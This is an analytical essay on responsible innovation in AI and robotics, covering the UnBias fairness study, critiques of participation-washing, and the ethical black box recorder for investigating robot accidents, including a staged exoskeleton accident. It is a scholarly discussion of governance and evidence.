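Thirty-nine people took part, in four groups: nine computer science undergraduates, seven postgraduate or postdoctoral computer scientists, ten people with postgraduate experience in social science or law, and 13 professionals already interested in debates about algorithms. They first saw only the results, chose their most and least preferred algorithms, wrote down their reasons and discussed them for 10 to 20 minutes. Then they received a short description of how each algorithm worked, chose again and discussed their choices again. They could name more than one algorithm each time.

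A3 was the favourite, with 27 choices in the first round and 24 in the second, but almost half of all the choices went to other algorithms. Webb and colleagues suggest that people who chose A3 may have cared most about overall satisfaction. But A3 also produced less inequality than A2 and A4, so somebody comparing those three could have preferred it for that reason.

In the second round, more people chose algorithms that balanced two aims. The descriptions or the discussion may have persuaded them, and the study's design cannot separate the two effects. A2's description could also mislead. A4 easily exceeded the 70% guarantee without being designed to, so A2's guarantee made no difference to the least happy student. None of the numerical results was statistically significant.

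The discussions were more informative. Participants nearly always treated the choice as a moral matter rather than a personal preference, as the remark in the study's title illustrates. They disagreed about what fairness required. Some wanted everyone to be at least slightly happy, while others accepted larger differences if nobody was very unhappy. One objected that equality means taking account of people's circumstances rather than treating everyone the same. Another pointed out that a student might not deserve a better topic.

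When the researchers asked what else they would like to know, participants often asked more about the situation than about the algorithms, such as whether a student was suited to a topic and how much harm a bad allocation would do. They disagreed about whether a professor who knew the students would allocate topics more fairly than software, or whether that knowledge would bias the professor. Webb and colleagues concluded that it would be very hard to call an algorithm fair across many contexts, and that regulators should set requirements for each area of application. They also thought that groups might agree on which algorithms were definitely unfair, which supports the case for a minimum standard.

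### Engagement without power

The UnBias researchers wanted to study people's reasoning, so it did not matter that the participants had no power over anybody's coursework. Participants' lack of power matters much more when a company or public body consults them about an AI system it intends to use. Critics call consultation "participation-washing" when it mainly benefits the organisers. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), which summarises this criticism, says that designers can use participation to manufacture consent for decisions they reached undemocratically. For example, the maker of the care robot could sell it to a local council, hold workshops with older people afterwards, change only the colour of the casing and advertise the robot as co-designed.

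*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that this problem is common and persistent. According to the paper, institutions have become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it constrain them. It attributes this partly to the documentation itself, because officials turn what people know into something they can record and filter out what does not fit. A grid of sixteen boxes could easily be used this way. If older people told the robot's designers that they wanted more human visitors, the team could enter the comment under "people" and continue with its existing design.

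Participants could resist if they had the authority to stop or change a project, but they rarely have it. *ONION* (2025) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and only the last is meant to correct imbalances of power. ORBIT teaches four levels of engagement, from consulting people to empowering them, but it advises researchers to choose the level that suits the decision, so the choice stays with the researchers. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI companies, where participants have only as much influence as the developer wants them to have. *Participatory AI* (2025) adds that when designers hold most of the power, communities may need tools for resisting a system more than invitations to help design it.

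Small groups also cannot speak for everyone who uses a general-purpose model. The coursework problem had one purpose and 34 affected people, all of whom had stated their preferences, whereas the developer of a language model cannot list all its uses or users. Recruiting more people would help only up to a point, because, as *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* points out, social groups are divided internally and their boundaries are contested. If the 39 highly educated UnBias participants could not agree about coursework, and kept asking for more context, a panel is unlikely to settle what a chatbot should do everywhere.

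*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends organising participation around specific domains. A hospital could ask its own patients and staff how it should use a language model to summarise their records. This would make the discussion concrete and the participants easier to identify, though it would give them no say in how the developer trained the model.

A voluntary framework does not bind companies. EPSRC can set conditions for the researchers it funds, but not for a firm that pays for its own research. UKRI, the national funding body that includes EPSRC, also directs companies to a standard called PAS 440 in *Responsible innovation*, but this is only guidance. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a much more elaborate scheme for governing language models, yet concedes that the scheme has limited means of making powerful companies comply. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026)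 objects to leaving companies in charge at all. It argues that a company's principles for its AI, however thoughtful, lack the legitimacy that only democratic authorisation can provide.

Researchers may do everything RRI asks and still be unable to act on the problems they foresee. Raman (2014), in *Making Responsible Innovation Matter*, found that scientists who promoted bioenergy had widely anticipated today's worries about land use and single-crop farming but could not control them. She concluded that RRI needs policies beyond individual research projects. There is also little evidence about RRI's effect within projects. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot study of EPSRC-funded researchers, began from the observation that hardly anyone had tested whether training in responsible innovation changes how people design things.

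### Replies, and the problem of commercial pressure

Jirotka and her co-authors had already conceded much of this. *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* describes the framework as "not a panacea", admits that people can misuse engagement for their own ends, and says that conflicts between opposed interests will not disappear overnight. Jirotka and her colleagues hoped the framework would help researchers understand their own and others' positions, and so lead to better-informed debate and decisions. *Towards a closer dialogue between policy and practice* (Grimpe, Hartswood and Jirotka, 2014) had similarly called for a pragmatic, "unromantic" version of RRI. Most of the criticisms do not undermine these modest aims, but a framework that only improves debate cannot be the main way of governing AI.

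Some objections to public involvement are weaker than they look. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that residents can decide on a system's objectives, its limits and the risks they will accept, while experts work out how to build it. The public can therefore contribute even if the funder who thought it could not judge technical proposals was probably right about the technical details. UnBias offers some support for this division of labour. One participant from a non-technical group called the technical descriptions "gibberish" but found a worked example helpful. To the complaint that participation costs too much, *The urban right to AI* replies that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure and could spend more on consultation for AI systems that carry higher risks.

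These replies do not deal with companies that don't want to take part. Jirotka addressed this more directly in her recent interview with the University of Oxford, where she described a "commercial drive" to release systems before anyone fully understands their consequences, and said that "we have to somehow get a grip on that". A firm that spends a year consulting older people about its care robot will reach the market after a rival that doesn't, and persuasion is unlikely to be enough if responsible companies lose business this way.

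In *Anticipatory Governance in the Technology Sector* (2021), Widdicks, Knowles and colleagues, including Jirotka, argued that companies that miss their carbon emissions targets have a competitive advantage if nobody rewards meeting the targets or punishes neglecting them. They therefore called for oversight and enforcement. This is a considerable change of emphasis from the 2017 article, which described responsible behaviour more as care and responsiveness than as accountability, in the sense of having to answer for what happened.

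Enforcement also makes it harder to refuse to define responsibility, since a regulator cannot penalise a company for breaking a rule that nobody has written. The UnBias recommendation to set requirements for each area of application could let regulators enforce specific rules without a general definition. For example, a regulator of care robots could require that the person receiving care can always see who is controlling the machine, without having to define responsible innovation for search engines.

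## Investigating robot accidents: the ethical black box

Rules for care robots will not prevent every accident. If a robot hurts somebody, investigators have to find out what it did and who was directing it. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Jirotka and Alan Winfield proposed that every robot carry a recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store the robot's sensor readings and data about its internal state. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical to do without one. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (2019), Winfield added that the law should require it in all robots and some other AI systems.

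The argument from aviation is partly practical. Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement, which help investigators work out why an aircraft crashed and how to prevent another crash. The argument is also about trust. In *Responsible Robotics*, published by bidt, a Bavarian research institute, Jirotka suggests that people keep flying after disasters partly because an impartial investigation helps them understand what happened and gives them some closure. She expects investigations of robot accidents to do the same. This is plausible, but people also trust aircraft because crashes are rare, and a new kind of robot would not yet have a good safety record, even if it carried a recorder.

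Jirotka and Winfield's main concern is social robots, built to interact with people in ordinary surroundings such as a home. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, expect these to have more accidents than factory robots, which usually work behind safety cages and have trained operators. A care robot may share a kitchen with a frail person who has had no training. Few figures exist to check this forecast against. A US government institute counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, but nobody was systematically counting accidents with social robots. The researchers knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a newspaper reported it.

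Jirotka led RoboTIPS, an EPSRC-funded project that ran from March 2019 to February 2024, with Winfield as co-investigator. The team built recorders for several robots, including two small ones, e-puck and MIRO. It also staged mock accidents in which volunteers played the victims and witnesses, while investigators tried to establish what had happened.

### What the recorder stores

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents the first draft of an open standard, free for anyone to use. Each recorder holds one record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person to contact, and an index that gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the other records describe what the robot was doing, and the recorder overwrites the oldest of them when its storage is full. Data travel only from the robot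 to the recorder, so recording does not affect the robot's behaviour.

The draft gives an example from a small wheeled robot, shown here in part:

| Data | Recorded value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 20 April 2022, 16:40:20 | When the recorder wrote the record |
| Wheel angles | −175.54 and 102.09 | Positions of the left and right wheels |
| Infrared sensors 6 and 7 | 0.23 and 0.15 | Higher than the 0.05 from each of the other six sensors |
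| Decision | 0020: obstacle detected | Turn left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
| Checksum | CFA3569A | A code calculated from the record, used to detect corrupted data |

If this robot had run into somebody standing on its left, an investigator could see from the record that the robot was turning away from something on its right and that the other sensors were giving low readings. She could then check whether the left sensors were working.

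The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. The recorder stores user commands whenever they occur. The fixed intervals are long for recording an accident. A flight recorder takes its main measurements several times a second. With the suggested settings, a robot could bump into someone's legs and back away between two records.

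Nearly all the data about the robot's behaviour are also optional, including images, sound, motor positions, and decisions and the reasons for them. A manufacturer could comply by storing little more than a series of times and checksums. Some flexibility makes sense because robots have different sensors, but the standard could have required manufacturers to record data from whichever sensors a robot has. Manufacturers or operators decide what the decision codes mean, so an investigator would need their help to interpret the codes.

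The draft does not cover hardware, so it sets no standard for how well a recorder should survive fire, water or impact. Its checksum can reveal accidental damage to a record but offers little protection against tampering, because someone who alters the record can calculate a new checksum to match. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield described the draft as incomplete and asked for comments.

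### A mock accident with an exoskeleton

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident that the team staged in February 2024 in a pretend warehouse at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The robot, made by Tribonix, was an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms that helps the wearer lift things. Sensors measure electrical activity in the wearer's biceps and triceps, and the exoskeleton uses these signals to decide when to drive its elbow motors. Once a second, the recorder was meant to store four muscle readings, two decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

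Student volunteers played Paul, who wore the exoskeleton; his co-worker and supervisor Mike; a second supervisor; a senior manager; and a paramedic. Appolinaire Etoundi, one of the researchers, played the manufacturer's representative. The volunteers improvised their lines, and only the one playing Paul knew the whole scenario beforehand.

In the story, Paul and Mike argue while shelving boxes. They scuffle, and Mike falls, hurts his back and goes home. The manager advises Paul to take a break, but he resumes lifting before a replacement supervisor arrives. A box then falls on his face, and the supervisor finds him unconscious on the floor.

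The scenario gave the witnesses conflicting accounts. Mike said Paul had used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him on purpose. Paul denied pushing him and said Mike had been trying to throw him off balance. Paul also said he had almost reached the shelf when the box fell, and that the exoskeleton had stopped him from protecting his face. The manager suspected that Paul was upset after the scuffle and had made a wrong movement. The paramedic had been unable to move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton was stiff.

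Carl Macrae, a professor who studies safety in aviation and healthcare, led the investigation with Jack Hughes. They arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed all six characters and then examined the log. They soon realised they were investigating two accidents.

The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But a real fault that day had prevented the recorder from storing the muscle readings, which might have shown whether Paul had tried to push. The recorder also measured only the elbows, so it could have missed a shove with the shoulder. The investigators could not decide between the two men and reported low confidence in their findings.

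The investigators were much more confident about the falling box. Every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of Paul's fall, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power while he was lifting. They were right about the power loss. The team had deliberately disconnected the exoskeleton, although for safety they did so when Paul was not moving a box. The finding supported Paul's account and made the manager's explanation less likely. The investigators also thought Paul should have followed the manager's advice and waited for a supervisor.

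Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous" evidence of a power failure, but they also report that the investigators' debriefing exposed an ambiguity, because a broken recorder could produce zeros too. They therefore recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal to confirm that the robot is switched on and working. Without one, the best evidence for a power failure was that the log matched Paul's and the paramedic's descriptions of a rigid arm.

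The investigators recommended keeping co-workers at a safe distance and making a manager's instruction to stop work compulsory. They also wanted a design that would not freeze under load when the power failed. The unplanned fault led them to recommend an alarm for faulty muscle sensors.

### How much the mock accidents prove

A staged accident provides weaker evidence than Jirotka's earlier fieldwork in real workplaces. Paul could not lose his job, and the manufacturer's representative had no lawyer telling him what to say. Real investigations take weeks or months, while this one took part of a day. The team also chose a power failure, which is easy to see in a log. No second pair of investigators worked without the log, so the exercise cannot show how much the recorder added to the testimony.

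The investigators were not fully independent either. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) set out a plan for an earlier mock accident in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* and said that the investigating team would include none of the project's researchers. Macrae, who co-wrote that plan, did not know the scenario in 2024, but he had helped to develop the method he was testing.

In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues defend mock investigations as "quasi-naturalistic", meaning that people respond spontaneously to a situation researchers have arranged. They compare this with Suchman's photocopier study, which revealed problems the machine's designers had not expected. There was also no established practice of investigating social robot accidents for them to observe. The exoskeleton exercise partly supports their defence. Macrae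 and Hughes struggled to understand the data, asked for software that could plot or replay them, and said they had needed an exoskeleton expert. Such findings can improve a recorder even if they do not show that it would work after a real accident.

Some accidents are too distressing to stage. In June 2023 the team held a mock investigation into the case of a girl who had become addicted to her robotic dog, whose behaviour changed because of a software virus. They did not stage the events themselves, partly for ethical reasons (Responsible Technology Institute, 2023). *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru et al., 2021) describes a study that used video calls instead of a staged accident. Twenty-two people each played a neighbour who finds an elderly woman called Rose on the floor beside her care robot. They chose what to do as a researcher told the story and showed them drawings,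 and later described what they remembered. Their testimony was detailed and they showed no apparent distress, but the researchers acknowledge that participants may not have responded as they would in a real emergency.

### "Not the arbiter of truth"

The ethical black box supplies evidence for expert investigators but does not determine who was to blame. Jirotka told the University of Oxford that it is "not the arbiter of truth". A longer, fictional version of Rose's accident in *Robot Accident Investigation* shows why. Rose slips from a chair while reaching into a high cupboard, and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The log contains no record of the fall, but it shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home, and that its camera and other sensors were producing faulty data.

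The log does not show what damaged the sensors. A cleaner tells the investigators that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex requires. Her testimony suggests that the apparent technical fault is a problem with how the complex looks after its robots.

The investigators connect such facts through why-because analysis, checking for each suspected cause whether the outcome would still have happened without it. Rose had forgotten to wear her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have helped, because it also relied on the hub and the connection was down. The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm. They recommend a backup connection and advise against using disinfectant on the robot. The researchers invented both the log and the testimony, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

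This use of evidence reflects Jirotka's earlier view that people produce knowledge together. Like colleagues in the dealing room, investigators depend on context, and have to work out what a row of zeros means by comparing it with what people saw. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues therefore argue that the recorder makes robots safer only as part of a social process of investigation. They compare the recorder with the psychiatric clinic's files, but unlike those files, it has to produce data that strangers can interpret after an accident nobody foresaw.

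People may trust a log too much even when they also have testimony. Macrae and Hughes warned that logs can be persuasive but incomplete. They also thought afterwards that they should have read the data before the interviews, so that they could ask better questions. Testimony about robots can be hard to interpret too. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, report that investigators expect witnesses to describe a social robot as shy or as behaving oddly, as they might describe a person or an animal. An investigator would have to find out what the robot physically did to give that impression.

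### Recording a decision without explaining it

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes a stronger claim, that the recorder would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. This could work if the robot follows explicit rules. For example, if the robot is programmed to stop when a person is within a metre, a log of the distance it measured and the rule it applied would largely explain why it kept moving.

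Many robots instead rely on machine learning, in which software adjusts a very large number of internal values during training. A recorder might store the camera image and the decision to keep moving, but nothing between them that a person could read as a reason. Salvini and colleagues, who include Jirotka and Winfield, accept that even experts often cannot explain such decisions. RoboTIPS also wanted robots to answer questions such as "why did you just do that?" in ordinary language. But Salvini and colleagues warn that an explanation generated afterwards may not match the process that produced the decision, and that investigators should not take it at face value. A robot that consults its own recorder to answer them also breaks the rule that data travel only one way.

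The objection shows that a recorder will not always reveal why a robot acted, but a recorder can still be useful. Investigators found a power failure and, in Rose's story, a lost connection without having to explain a learned decision. They might also replay the recorded inputs through a copy of the robot's software, changing one input at a time to see whether the decision changes. This would require the complete inputs and the exact version of the software. The draft standard requires neither, and a camera image every ten seconds would rarely be enough.

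### Recording in somebody's home

More frequent images and sound would help investigators but make the recorder more intrusive. Under the draft standard, a home robot could store pictures, conversations and every command it received. The log in Rose's story records where she and her visitors were in the flat over the previous 24 hours. The recorder eventually overwrites old data, but not necessarily soon, since one example in the draft covers two months.

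Aviation had similar conflicts over recorders that store pilots' conversations, first about privacy and later about protecting the recordings, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Pilots are at least recorded at work, whereas a care robot's owner is at home, and her visitors may not know it has a recorder. The draft allows a manufacturer to leave out cameras and microphones, which protects privacy but may remove evidence that an investigator needs. The draft also has no rules on who may see the data.

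Privacy can also be a reason to withhold evidence. Salvini and colleagues cite Apple's refusal to unlock a killer's iPhone after the 2015 San Bernardino attack, and Amazon's refusal in 2017 to give police data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. They ask whether robots that report what they witness would make people safer or become another means of surveillance, but do not settle the question. Public opinion may depend on the type of robot. In a survey they cite about a driverless car that hits a child with no witnesses, 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such a collision, but they might feel differently about a recorder in their bedroom.

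### Who would investigate

Aviation also has public bodies that investigate accidents. In 2020 Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues found no equivalent for social robots. In England, someone could report an accident in a care home to the Care Quality Commission or the Health and Safety Executive, but the researchers doubted that either had the expertise to investigate robots. They wanted such regulators to set up specialist branches and record all accidents and near misses. Until then, some victims would have to rely on the manufacturer, which has an interest in the result.

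The researchers' own proposal does not entirely avoid this problem. Their investigation team would include an independent lead investigator and independent experts, but also one of the manufacturer's senior engineers and a senior manager from the place where the accident happened. Both know things that the others need. In Rose's case, though, the manager might come from the retirement complex whose cleaning rules had damaged the robot. It would be safer to require both organisations to give evidence but not let them help write the conclusions.

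Aviation also separates learning from blame. Investigators may use the information they collect in a major inquiry only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This encourages people to speak openly. The 2017 proposal, by contrast, described the recorder as essential for establishing "accountability and responsibility", where accountability has its governance sense. Rose's cleaner might say less about the disinfectant if she thought her employer would dismiss her. But if the family could never use the log in court, they might struggle to prove that the manufacturer had been negligent. Investigators and courts could have separate rules for using the same data, but a technical standard cannot create those rules.

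The draft standard has no legal force of its own. Its drafters hoped that regulators would require recorders, and they presented it to policymakers at a parliamentary roundtable, according to the Responsible Technology Institute. Manufacturers have other reasons to keep logs. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording a robot's sensor, behaviour and control data, ideally without loss of detail, and providing software to replay them after a failure. These data are much richer than the draft standard requires, and the replay software resembles what Macrae and Hughes asked for. But they are meant to help developers improve the robot, and an outside investigator would still need access to the data.

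*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) addresses access more directly for AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence. It recommends that developers keep complete logs of inputs and outputs for an initial period, extend that period if an incident needs further investigation, and be prepared to share the logs with investigators. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data by default, so there might be no log to share after an incident involving one of them.
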